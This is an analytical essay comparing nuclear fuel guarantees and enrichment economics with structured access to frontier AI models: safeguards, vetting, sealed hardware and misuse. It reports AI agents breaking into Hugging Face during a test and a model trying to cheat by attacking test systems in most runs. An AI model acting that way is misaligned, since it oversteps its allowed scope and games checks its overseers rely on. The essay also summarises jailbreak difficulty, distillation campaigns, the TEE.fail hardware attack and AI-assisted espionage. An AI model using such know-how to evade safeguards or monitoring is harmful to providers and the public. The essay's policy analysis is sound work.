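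The 1978 law also contained an early version of the bargain. It required the president to negotiate an international fuel authority and to propose an interim stockpile of LEU, enough to generate up to 100,000 megawatt-years of electricity. That much could run a 1,000-megawatt reactor for a century, while the IAEA's present bank could run one for about three years. States could benefit only if they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants and put existing ones under international auspices. Neither the authority nor the stockpile was ever created.

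A fuel guarantee best addresses distrust of suppliers, but the IAEA's fuel bank would have helped little in the crises of 1974 and 1978. In 1974 the problem was future contracts for whole fleets of reactors, and the bank's three reloads would have met little of that demand. In 1978 the countries that lost their fuel had no comprehensive safeguards agreements, so they would have been ineligible. The bank would be more useful to a country that has accepted comprehensive safeguards and then has a dispute with its supplier about something else.

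### What a national plant costs

Governments also want enrichment for profit, jobs and a more advanced industry. Whether a plant pays depends mostly on how many reactors it serves.

The four reactors in the United Arab Emirates need 902 tonnes of natural uranium a year, or about 225 tonnes each, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements*. If the enrichment plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the tails, 225 tonnes yields about 22 tonnes of fuel at 4.5 percent and takes about 137,000 SWU. At $200 per SWU, roughly the market price in 2025, enriching one reactor's fuel costs about $27 million a year.

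For the cost of a plant, the best modern comparison is Urenco's site in New Mexico. Urenco says it has invested about $5 billion there, and the plant produces about 4.3 million SWU a year, Power Magazine reports. That would serve about 31 reactors like the Emirati ones. Smaller plants usually cost more per unit of capacity, because a small site still needs guards, licences, laboratories and equipment for handling cylinders. Engineers often estimate this effect by assuming that cost rises with capacity to the power of about 0.7, which means that doubling the capacity adds 62 percent to the cost. On that assumption, a plant for one reactor would cost

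$5 billion × (137,000 ÷ 4,300,000)<sup>0.7</sup> ≈ $450 million.

Suppose the owner needs 10 percent of the investment each year to recover it with interest, and spends $30 per SWU to run the plant. Enrichment would then cost $49 million a year, compared with $27 million to buy the same amount abroad. The same assumptions can be used to calculate how many reactors a plant would have to supply to break even.

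| Market price per SWU | One reactor's yearly enrichment bill | Reactors needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $14 million | About 170 |
| $150 | $21 million | About 28 |
| $200 | $27 million | About 9 |
| $250 | $34 million | About 4 |

The number of reactors a country needs for an enrichment plant to pay depends heavily on the price of enrichment. At $100, a plant wouldn't pay for any country, since even the United States has only 94 reactors. The market price was below $50 in 2018, so a government that built a plant for nine reactors on the basis of today's prices would be taking a large risk.

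These figures are rough and could be too high or too low. Centrifuge plants consist of many identical cascades, so small ones may be less expensive than the rule of thumb implies. If cost rose in proportion to capacity, a plant of any size would produce at about $146 per SWU. But the calculation also assumes that the buyer can get proven centrifuges at Urenco's costs. A newcomer would probably have to develop its own, which would be less efficient.

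Small national enrichment plants lose money, as critics often point out, but the loss is small compared with the value of the electricity. An Emirati reactor generates about 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so an extra $22 million a year for home enrichment adds only about 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. A government that badly wanted independence could afford that. It could also get a lot of security for less money by storing spare fuel. At early 2011 prices, a year's supply for one large reactor would have cost about a sixth as much as a small enrichment plant.

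Some governments hope to sell enriched uranium as well as use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* quotes the Saudi energy minister, who said in 2019 that his country wanted "the full cycle", from producing uranium to enriching and using it. In 2023 he also spoke of exporting fuel. Brazil has large uranium deposits and would rather sell fuel than ore.

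The market for new enrichment suppliers has improved because the United States is phasing out Russian uranium, with its waivers ending on 1 January 2028. A newcomer would still enter late. Even Urenco, with decades of experience, expects to start building its next American plant in 2029 and to reach full capacity there only in 2036, according to Power Magazine. A fuel guarantee might persuade a finance ministry that the country doesn't need its own plant to secure its fuel supply, but it offers nothing to a government that wants to sell enrichment. A share in a jointly owned plant suits such a government better.

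### Keeping a weapon option open

No government admits to wanting enrichment as a way to build a bomb later, so the evidence of this motive comes from what governments built and what a few of them disclosed afterwards.

South Africa is the clearest case of a state with both civilian and military motives for enrichment. It described its programme as peaceful but used a pilot plant to make highly enriched uranium and built six bombs. It then dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The United States had refused to supply fuel, which gave South Africa a plausible civilian reason to enrich, and for a while that reason was partly true. When a state can have both motives, it is hard for outsiders to tell which matters more.

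A plant's size can suggest whether a state wants it for fuel or for weapons. Kemp estimates that a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would cost $20 million, which is less than one large reactor's annual enrichment bill at $200 per SWU. A plant too small to make sense as a source of fuel can therefore be a cheap route to a weapon. But a small plant may also be a pilot for a larger one. Argentina and Brazil both developed enrichment secretly under military governments, but neither is known to have decided to build a bomb. In 1991 they set up a joint inspection agency, and they have kept their plants under inspection since.

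A state may also want enrichment to fuel nuclear-powered submarines, which are a military use of nuclear energy but not a nuclear weapon. Brazil's navy has long wanted one. Suppliers of civilian fuel generally forbid its military use, and the IAEA's fuel bank releases uranium only for power plants, so neither can supply a submarine.

Fear of a cut-off does not seem to be the main reason states refuse to give up enrichment, because some states with secure fuel supplies have also refused. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and South Korea can all buy reactor fuel on the world market, and all three depend on American cooperation, but only the Emirates gave up enrichment permanently.

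### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirates agreed in 2009 to give up enrichment and reprocessing permanently and to accept an additional protocol. American officials came to call these terms the "gold standard" for nuclear cooperation. The terms were part of a 123 agreement, named after the section of the US Atomic Energy Act that requires one before American companies can export reactors and certain other nuclear goods.

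The Emirates gave up little by promising not to enrich uranium. They had no enrichment programme, no engineers whose jobs depended on one and no uranium industry. Four reactors are also too few to make an enrichment plant economical unless prices are very high. In return, they got American approval in time to order South Korean reactors that contain American technology. Those reactors produced 22 percent of the country's electricity in 2025.

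The Emirates did not rely on a fuel bank, although they helped pay for the IAEA's. In 2012 their nuclear company signed contracts with six suppliers from several countries, so a dispute with any one of them would be manageable. The Emirates can also ask the United States to renegotiate their terms if it gives another state in the Middle East better ones.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia refused the same terms, and the disagreement held up its talks with the United States for years. The two countries signed a 30-year agreement in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Energy's announcement, *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), promises the highest standards of nonproliferation but doesn't mention enrichment. The day after the announcement, President Trump wrote that "there will be no enrichment of material", according to the American Nuclear Society's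 *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal*.

The U.S.-Saudi nuclear cooperation agreement that went to Congress on 24 August includes a path to enrichment of up to 20 percent and does not require an additional protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The agreement relies instead on separate American-Saudi safeguards, which appear to cover only the sites where the two countries work together. Two side letters remain secret.

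Saudi Arabia would import enriched uranium at first, while the U.S. and Saudi governments spent two years studying whether an enrichment plant in the kingdom would be commercially viable. If they concluded it was needed, American companies and their suppliers would build one. Enrichment would initially be limited to 5 percent, and a further study would consider 20 percent. Ynetnews' *US intelligence warns Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that American companies would control the technology and not share it. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, doubts that the United States could stop knowledge from leaking or protect the plant in a war. She also notes that the United States has never supplied enrichment technology under such an agreement.

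If the study is limited to fuel costs, its findings should discourage enrichment. Saudi Arabia has no power reactors, and the World Nuclear Association lists only two as proposed. On the assumptions used above, a plant serving two large reactors would produce at almost $300 per SWU, about 50% above the 2025 price. But even if the result is negative, Saudi Arabia could enrich alone or with another foreign partner after 10 years, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Davenport. The United States has therefore obtained a delay and, at most, a temporary promise not to enrich.

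Saudi leaders have spoken unusually openly about acquiring nuclear weapons. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that his country would follow if Iran built a bomb, and in 2023 he said "we have to get one", as Arms Control Today reported. According to Ynetnews, American intelligence agencies told Congress in 2026 that Saudi Arabia had not ruled out developing nuclear weapons. This doesn't prove that it has decided to develop them, and its government says its programme is peaceful. But a better fuel guarantee would probably not have changed its position on enrichment, since the kingdom has no reactor that could run short of fuel.

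The Trump administration argues that the agreement keeps Saudi Arabia from turning to China or Russia, and that having American companies at the plant would make diversion difficult. The first point has some merit, since Chinese, French, South Korean and Russian companies were all approved bidders for the Saudi reactors by 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Having several possible suppliers gave Saudi Arabia the bargaining power that Gheorghe's theory predicts. But conceding enrichment weakens the example set by the Emirates, which can now ask for the same concession.

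The agreement takes effect after 90 days of continuous congressional session unless Congress blocks it, as the Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* explains. On 3 December, AGSI wrote in *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) that it expected the agreement to come into force later that month. Trump has said the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the text contains no such condition. The Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, so the next Congress could still obstruct the deal.

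### South Korea

South Korea has the strongest economic case for building an enrichment plant of any country without one. It has 26 reactors, which supply 31 percent of its electricity, and four more under construction. The World Nuclear Association puts its uranium needs at 4,703 tonnes a year, the most of any country that doesn't enrich. Its fleet has the capacity of about 19 Emirati reactors, enough for a national plant to pay for itself at an enrichment price of $200 per SWU but not at $150.

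South Korea needs American consent to enrich or reprocess material covered by its current agreement with the United States. It wants to revise those terms, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. The Saudi deal strengthened its sense of grievance. The Korea Times' editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) contrasted the concession to Saudi Arabia, which has no reactors, with the restrictions on South Korea, an American ally with a large civilian nuclear industry.

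Besides money and status, security can be a motive. South Korea had a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, which it abandoned under American pressure, and it now faces a nuclear-armed North Korea. In opinion polls, majorities regularly favour a South Korean bomb. The government says it wants enrichment for civilian purposes, and the size of its reactor fleet makes that believable. But an enrichment plant would shorten the path to a weapon if a later government wanted one.

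South Korea also wants nuclear-powered submarines. In a joint statement of November 2025, the United States approved their construction, promised to work on finding fuel for them, and backed a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing. Formal negotiations opened in Seoul in June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). In September South Korea told the IAEA that it wanted to discuss special arrangements for submarine fuel, which ordinary safeguards do not fit.

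Progress then slowed. In late October an American official said in Seoul that he saw opportunities for cooperation on enrichment and reprocessing but that many issues remained. Around the same time, a senior South Korean official said the follow-up security talks were on hold, with no date for a second round, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026). The two sides had still not settled who would supply the submarine fuel or how enriched it would be. South Korea can already buy all the reactor fuel it needs. It is asking the United States for permission to make some of its own, which an additional supply guarantee would not provide.

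## How a centrally held AI model is served

An AI provider that keeps the weights answers requests one at a time, so it can set conditions for every answer. An enrichment company must set its conditions before it ships the fuel, and then relies on contracts and inspectors.

Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, set out the idea in *Structured access* (2022). He wrote that a developer has to limit what people can do with a model and stop them from removing those limits by altering or reverse engineering it. He thought both were easiest if the model ran in the cloud and users could interact with it only remotely. He also considered running models on the user's own machine with encrypted weights, but this gives the developer less control.

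In 2022 there were only a few early examples of structured access. It has since become the usual way American companies sell frontier models, and providers have added controls. They now check requests with separate AI systems and sell the same model with different safeguards to different customers. The US government also has a say in who gets access to some of the most capable models.

### One request, step by step

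Suppose an engineer at a health ministry wants to find security flaws in the software that stores patients' records. She uses Claude Fable 5, a model the American company Anthropic released in June 2026.

An ordinary account requires little more than an email address and a means of payment, but Anthropic reserves some security work for people it has vetted. According to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), applicants must provide a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations must provide a legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI's equivalent programme also requires individual applicants to have a physical security key. These checks help a provider keep out criminals and recognise people it has already banned. When a foreign government's security staff apply, the provider also learns who defends that government's computers.

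When the engineer sends her request, separate AI systems called classifiers check it for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from answering. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. If they flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice.

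According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and some of the flagged requests were harmless. The rate varied widely between users. Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model, so a hospital pharmacologist would have run into the restriction often and a translator almost never. The engineer is somewhere in between. She can ask to have the code reviewed and known flaws repaired, but asking for proof that an attacker could exploit a flaw may trigger the classifiers.

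The main model can also refuse a request that the classifiers let through. Developers train this behavior into the weights, so it needs no separate check and adds no delay. Like the classifiers, the model makes mistakes, and Anthropic warns even approved security teams that they may meet both refusals and blocks in permitted work. Some limits lead to a worse answer rather than a refusal. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 gave degraded answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. A state that wanted help training its own national model would have got less than Fable could give, which in effect enforces part of the recipient's pledge even if the state has not made one.

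A provider can also screen the answer as the model produces it, to catch a dangerous answer to a request that looked harmless. The provider must then either hold back each part until it is checked or cut the answer off midway.

A stricter method is to deliver only one kind of answer. In August 2026 Anthropic began running its code scanner on Mythos 5, a less restricted version of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that users choose the code to scan and get a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but can't give Mythos any other task. The engineer could therefore benefit from a model she can't question directly.

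The provider may keep a record of requests and answers after the model has responded. Many business customers used to have "zero data retention", under which the provider analyses requests and answers and then discards them. For Fable 5 and models of similar capability, Anthropic introduced a rule that it keeps all traffic for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. It promises not to train models on these records and to log every time an employee looks at them. Unless it qualifies for an exemption, a ministry that pastes in real patient records leaves them with a foreign company for a month.

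Both companies have been working on a way around this. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls and checks them there automatically. If a check flags something, the warning goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The system was not yet available when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, a later model in the same class. OpenAI's version sends the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

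This difference matters more for a state than for a business. A business warned about a dishonest employee will want to act on the warning. If a government is itself misusing the model, Anthropic's system would send the warning to that government, whereas OpenAI's would at least alert OpenAI. Nuclear safeguards would be worth little if only the inspected state saw the inspectors' findings. Anthropic's classifiers could still block individual requests, but they are poorly suited to detecting a project that someone has split into many harmless-looking pieces.

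Finally, the provider can suspend the account. Anthropic may remove a customer from its cyber programme "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A government can also force a suspension, as the American order of June 2026 did. The engineer's ministry has no stock of answers to draw on, so its staff lose the service at once, including those who only use it for letters.

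### Who gets the less restricted models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to release publicly. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and had found one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that could use the model for defence, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access.

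Anthropic chose the members, but its choices soon needed White House approval. According to the research institute ORF Middle East, the White House blocked a plan to expand the group from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and a shortage of computing capacity. Foreign governments had little influence over these decisions. Germany's central bank publicly called for European access. A Singaporean minister told parliament that his government had no direct access to Mythos and could not assume it would always get new frontier models early.

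On 2 June Anthropic expanded the project after consulting the US government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. All of them maintained code that could cause catastrophic harm if attacked, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This standard favours suppliers whose software is used worldwide. An attack on the health service of a country with five million people would affect far fewer, however badly that service needs protection, though it may benefit if its suppliers are members.

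NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). ENISA soon lost its place because of the American order, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

A week after the expansion, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for everyone and had all the safeguards, while Mythos 5 was for Glasswing members and had the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. Because the classifiers are separate from the main model, the company can offer many versions without training each one. The difference between an ordinary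 customer and a privileged one is largely a setting on the provider's computers, so the provider can extend or withdraw privileged access without delivering anything.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced this arrangement for cybersecurity with three levels, and Glasswing members were due to move to the highest.

| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
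| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

A government team that applies for Red Team Access has to name its leader, give its approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test. It also needs evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. A foreign grid operator would therefore have to tell Anthropic, and probably American officials, which attacks on its own grid it wants to rehearse.

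In August 2026 OpenAI opened two levels of its Daybreak programme, Blue and Red, The Stack reported. Blue members get fewer refusals when they use some of OpenAI's general models for defensive work, but newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards. Red members can also carry out authorised test attacks and use models that OpenAI trained specially for cybersecurity, though the strongest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval. Governments have their own application route for Blue.

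OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It says no contract or purchase can guarantee access. Approved customers may not pass their access on. However, OpenAI has a separate arrangement that lets partners such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco use the models to protect their clients, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Anthropic also lets firms use its models for clients if they get separate approval and give clients only finished work that their staff have reviewed. A national cybersecurity agency might use such an arrangement to protect hospitals and small towns that would never qualify on their own.

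The IAEA's fuel bank also screens applicants, but its Board approved the criteria in advance and an international official applies them. AI companies write and apply their own criteria, and can change them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power in cybersecurity.

The companies know their models best and can change their rules quickly, which is a practical reason to leave so much to them. Anthropic rewrote its rules twice in six months as its safeguards improved, while the IAEA and Kazakhstan took longer than that to agree on a warehouse for the fuel bank. The restrictions may also matter only briefly, because Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. But a state asked to give up the weights permanently needs rules that last longer than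 a product cycle, and neither company has offered any so far.

### What a state can do without the weights

An API already covers most of what ministries want from AI, such as translation, drafting letters, programming and help with research. The payment company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 took one day to make a change throughout a 50-million-line program, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. This is a customer's account in a product announcement, but governments with old software typically need this kind of work.

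The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly in most scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test in which models carry out research tasks on a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent with its safeguards and 75.3 percent without some of them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The loss can be much larger in biology. Anthropic's protein designers reported that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold, but a health ministry using Fable 5 in June would mostly have got the older model for such work.

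An API is also cheap to start using, because a ministry doesn't need its own data centre. At Fable 5's launch price, a request of about 1,500 English words with an answer half as long cost around 7 cents, so a million would have cost about $70,000.

Four other benefits usually need the weights.

| Benefit | API | API with fine-tuning | Weights on the state's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep modification | No | In part | Yes |
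| Use without an internet connection | No | No | Yes |
| Secrecy from the provider | In part, if the provider keeps no records | In part, but the provider also receives the training examples | Yes |
| Guaranteed continuity | No | No | Yes, as long as the computers last |

Deep modification includes retraining the model on a large body of text, removing its refusals and examining its inner workings for hidden behaviour. Offline use matters for ships, embassies and disaster areas. Cheng, Contente and colleagues add in *OML* (2024) that the owner of a model behind an API can filter requests, alter answers or swap in a different model without the user's consent. A court relying on such a model could find that the model treats similar cases differently from one month to the next, and would have no old copy to compare it with.

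A customer without the weights can still adapt the model in some ways by fine-tuning it through an API. The customer uploads examples, such as medical letters in the national language paired with good translations. The provider trains a copy of the model, or a small add-on to it, on these examples and keeps the result on its own computers for the customer to use. Shevlane included this kind of fine-tuning in structured access.

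Fine-tuning works well for terminology, official formats and narrow tasks such as sorting applications. It works much less well for languages the model has had little training in, because learning a language takes far more text than customers normally upload. The provider also decides which models customers can fine-tune and which examples it accepts, partly because customers could otherwise remove the model's refusals. Fine-tuning can also make a customer more dependent on the provider, because a ministry that has spent a year improving its version can keep the examples but can't take that version to another provider.

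### Sealed hardware in the recipient's country

In an intermediate arrangement, the model runs in a data centre in the recipient's country, but the host can't read its weights. This resembles black-box supply of centrifuges and depends on confidential computing, a feature of modern chips.

The provider encrypts the weights and sends them to the host's data centre. When the machines there start up, their processors produce a report of the machines' hardware and software, signed with secret keys that the manufacturer built into the processors. The provider checks the report and, if satisfied, releases the key that decrypts the weights. The processors decrypt the weights only inside protected memory, which the data centre's administrators can't read. Requests also reach the model encrypted.

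In principle this protects both sides. The host doesn't get the weights, and if the software sends nothing back, the provider doesn't see the host's requests. The model can run without an internet connection. But the provider loses several of the controls it would have if it served the model through an API. Classifiers can still block requests inside the sealed machines, but nobody outside can see patterns of misuse, and the provider can't suspend users because it doesn't know who they are.

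The provider can still limit how long the decryption key remains valid. If the machines need a new key every month, the host has at most a month of service after a dispute. With a key that lasts a year, the host would have about as much time to find another supplier as a country with a freshly fuelled reactor. A longer validity period gives the host more security but leaves the provider with less power to stop misuse. The two sides could negotiate this period much as states negotiate the size of a fuel reserve.

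Companies already sell parts of this arrangement. Anthropic's models run in the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so their weights are on other companies' computers. In 2025, Google began offering its Gemini models on servers that customers can keep in their own buildings and disconnect from the internet. These servers use Nvidia chips that support confidential computing. The record-keeping system that Anthropic is developing is a smaller step because it moves only the customer's records, not the model.

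Experts disagree about how well the hardware would resist attacks by its own host. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses less than $1,000 of equipment. They placed a device between the processor and its memory, recorded the traffic and extracted the keys that Intel and AMD machines use to prove they are genuine. With those keys, an unprotected machine can pass as a protected one. The researchers showed that the attack also undermines the protection of Nvidia's AI chips.

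Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their protection. That is reasonable for a cloud company, which can guard its own building and uses encryption as a second barrier. But a host state controls the building, can let engineers work on the machines for months and can prevent anyone from reporting it. The provider would therefore also need tamper-proof cabinets, cameras and perhaps its own staff on site, though the host could expel them.

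Cheng and colleagues propose a different method, which relies less on the hardware. The user has a copy of the model, but it works properly only with the owner's permission for each request. To ask a question *x*, the user sends the owner a code h(*x*) computed from it. The owner returns a token

*p* = σ(h(*x*), *k*),

where *k* is the owner's secret key and σ is the function that makes the token. With a valid token the model gives a good answer, and without one it gives a poor one. If the code hides the question, the owner can count requests, charge for them or refuse them all, but can't screen them for dangerous content. The host gains privacy but not independence, because it needs a new token for every answer.

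Anyone who holds the model file could delete an ordinary password check, so the designers have to build the check into the model's calculations. Cheng and colleagues prove that no such scheme is perfectly secure against a user with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. Their working version relies on financial penalties and on hidden fingerprints that let the owner recognise a stolen model afterwards. These might deter a company, but a government that had decided to break the agreement would probably accept the exposure and the fine.

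A successful break-in would also do more damage than opening a sealed centrifuge, because the host could use the stolen weights immediately. On present evidence, a provider that wants to keep its best model's weights secret can safely put them only in countries it already trusts. In other countries, it could install an older model whose theft it could accept.

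## What a served model still gives away

Reactor fuel cannot explode as delivered, but an AI model's answers can do harm as soon as they arrive. A working program for breaking into a hospital's network needs no further processing, and a model that can operate computers may carry out the break-in itself. The provider therefore has to filter the service as well as withhold the weights.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, has measured how much a model's answers can help people who don't have its weights. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory plans for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), though a feasible plan is still a long way from a virus.

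A model can also do harm without a malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats misuse by customers and unauthorised actions by the model as separate dangers. After the break-in, OpenAI built a simulated test with very hard tasks and tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56 percent of runs, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test and had trained Astra to stay within its permitted scope.

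Users can get dangerous abilities from a served model by misusing the service, getting around its safeguards, training another model on its answers, or stealing the weights.

### Misuse within the service

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, for spying. The group worked through accounts on the ordinary service. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company detected and stopped the operation. The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

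By 2026 criminals and lone hackers were working the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, whose methods and targets looked to Anthropic like Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rewrote it until it went undetected. Defenders normally slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, so this took away much of the defenders' advantage.

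Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity, a subset of those it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It found attackers using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. All these figures come from the company that sells the model, and they include only the misuse it noticed.

Some misuse is hard to notice because each request looks ordinary. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, they talked with at least 25,000 users, who believed they were human. The requests looked to a filter like those of any role-play app. The fraud was in what the studio told its customers, and Claude's provider could not see that from a single conversation.

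Biology is harder still, because the same knowledge can help make a medicine or a weapon. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to 5 percent or 90, but no such measurement exists for an explanation of how a virus evades the immune system. Anthropic describes several cases of risky biological research on which its safeguards had very different effects.

In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the research, which would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform then began sending requests to other companies' more permissive models when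 Claude would refuse them, while using Claude to help edit the research papers.

A second researcher, studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models because the safeguards on the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic judges that the models gave mostly clerical help. In two other cases, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, and the classifier let nearly all of this work through. Anthropic had built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, but these were experts working on new compounds, often for a medical purpose. The company concluded that it could safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users.

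Vetting is awkward when the customer is a state. Both toxin projects belonged to state-supported research programmes, so a government asked to vouch for them would have had an interest in the answer. The IAEA sends inspectors for this reason, but an AI provider can inspect little besides the traffic on its own computers. Cutting off every suspect institution would also stop a lot of harmless work. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

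### Bypassing the safeguards

Users can try to get around a model's safeguards. A method that works is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI's testers have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have examined. The answers they got with these were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Jailbreaks have become much harder to find in some areas. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first with a publicly known method. The second took more than seven hours and required a new method. But these were single tests in one of the best-defended fields. AISI found that simple, widely available methods still worked on other recent systems, and that jailbreaks were usually easier to find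 for requests outside biology.

More capable models aren't automatically safer. In a public competition to attack AI systems, a model's score on a standard science test accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in its resistance to attack. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work each company put into its defences. The company's decision about how much work to do therefore affects both a state that buys access and its neighbours, and the state can't easily inspect it.

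OpenAI has published a more recent figure for cybersecurity. On its own collection of jailbreak attempts, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would need only eight attempts for about an even chance, since

1 − 0.915<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.51.

Real attempts aren't independent, and a method that has failed seven times will probably fail again. Separate classifiers also check the traffic, and a provider can close the account after the first few attempts. Still, the calculation shows why providers can't rely on refusals alone. They need to notice the failed attempts, which is easier if breaking in takes seven hours than if it takes ten minutes.

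Seven hours of expert time is a serious obstacle for an amateur, but a government can easily supply it, so filters are much better at keeping a customer state's citizens from misusing a model than at restraining the state's own intelligence service. To restrain the intelligence service, the provider would have to rely on monitoring and on the threat of cutting off access.

Stronger filters also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, including for people defending their own networks. Through the API, a false alarm from the system that monitors for unauthorised actions stops the task. If a ministry leaves an agent working overnight, it may stop after an hour without anyone noticing until morning.

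### Distillation

Through distillation, a laboratory can improve a weaker model by training it on a stronger one's replies, and keep the improved weights, without ever seeing the stronger model's weights. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In February 2026 three American developers disclosed large campaigns of this kind against their models, according to Just Security. OpenAI told a congressional committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had evaded its access restrictions to collect answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's September report added much larger numbers.

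| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 in 20 days |

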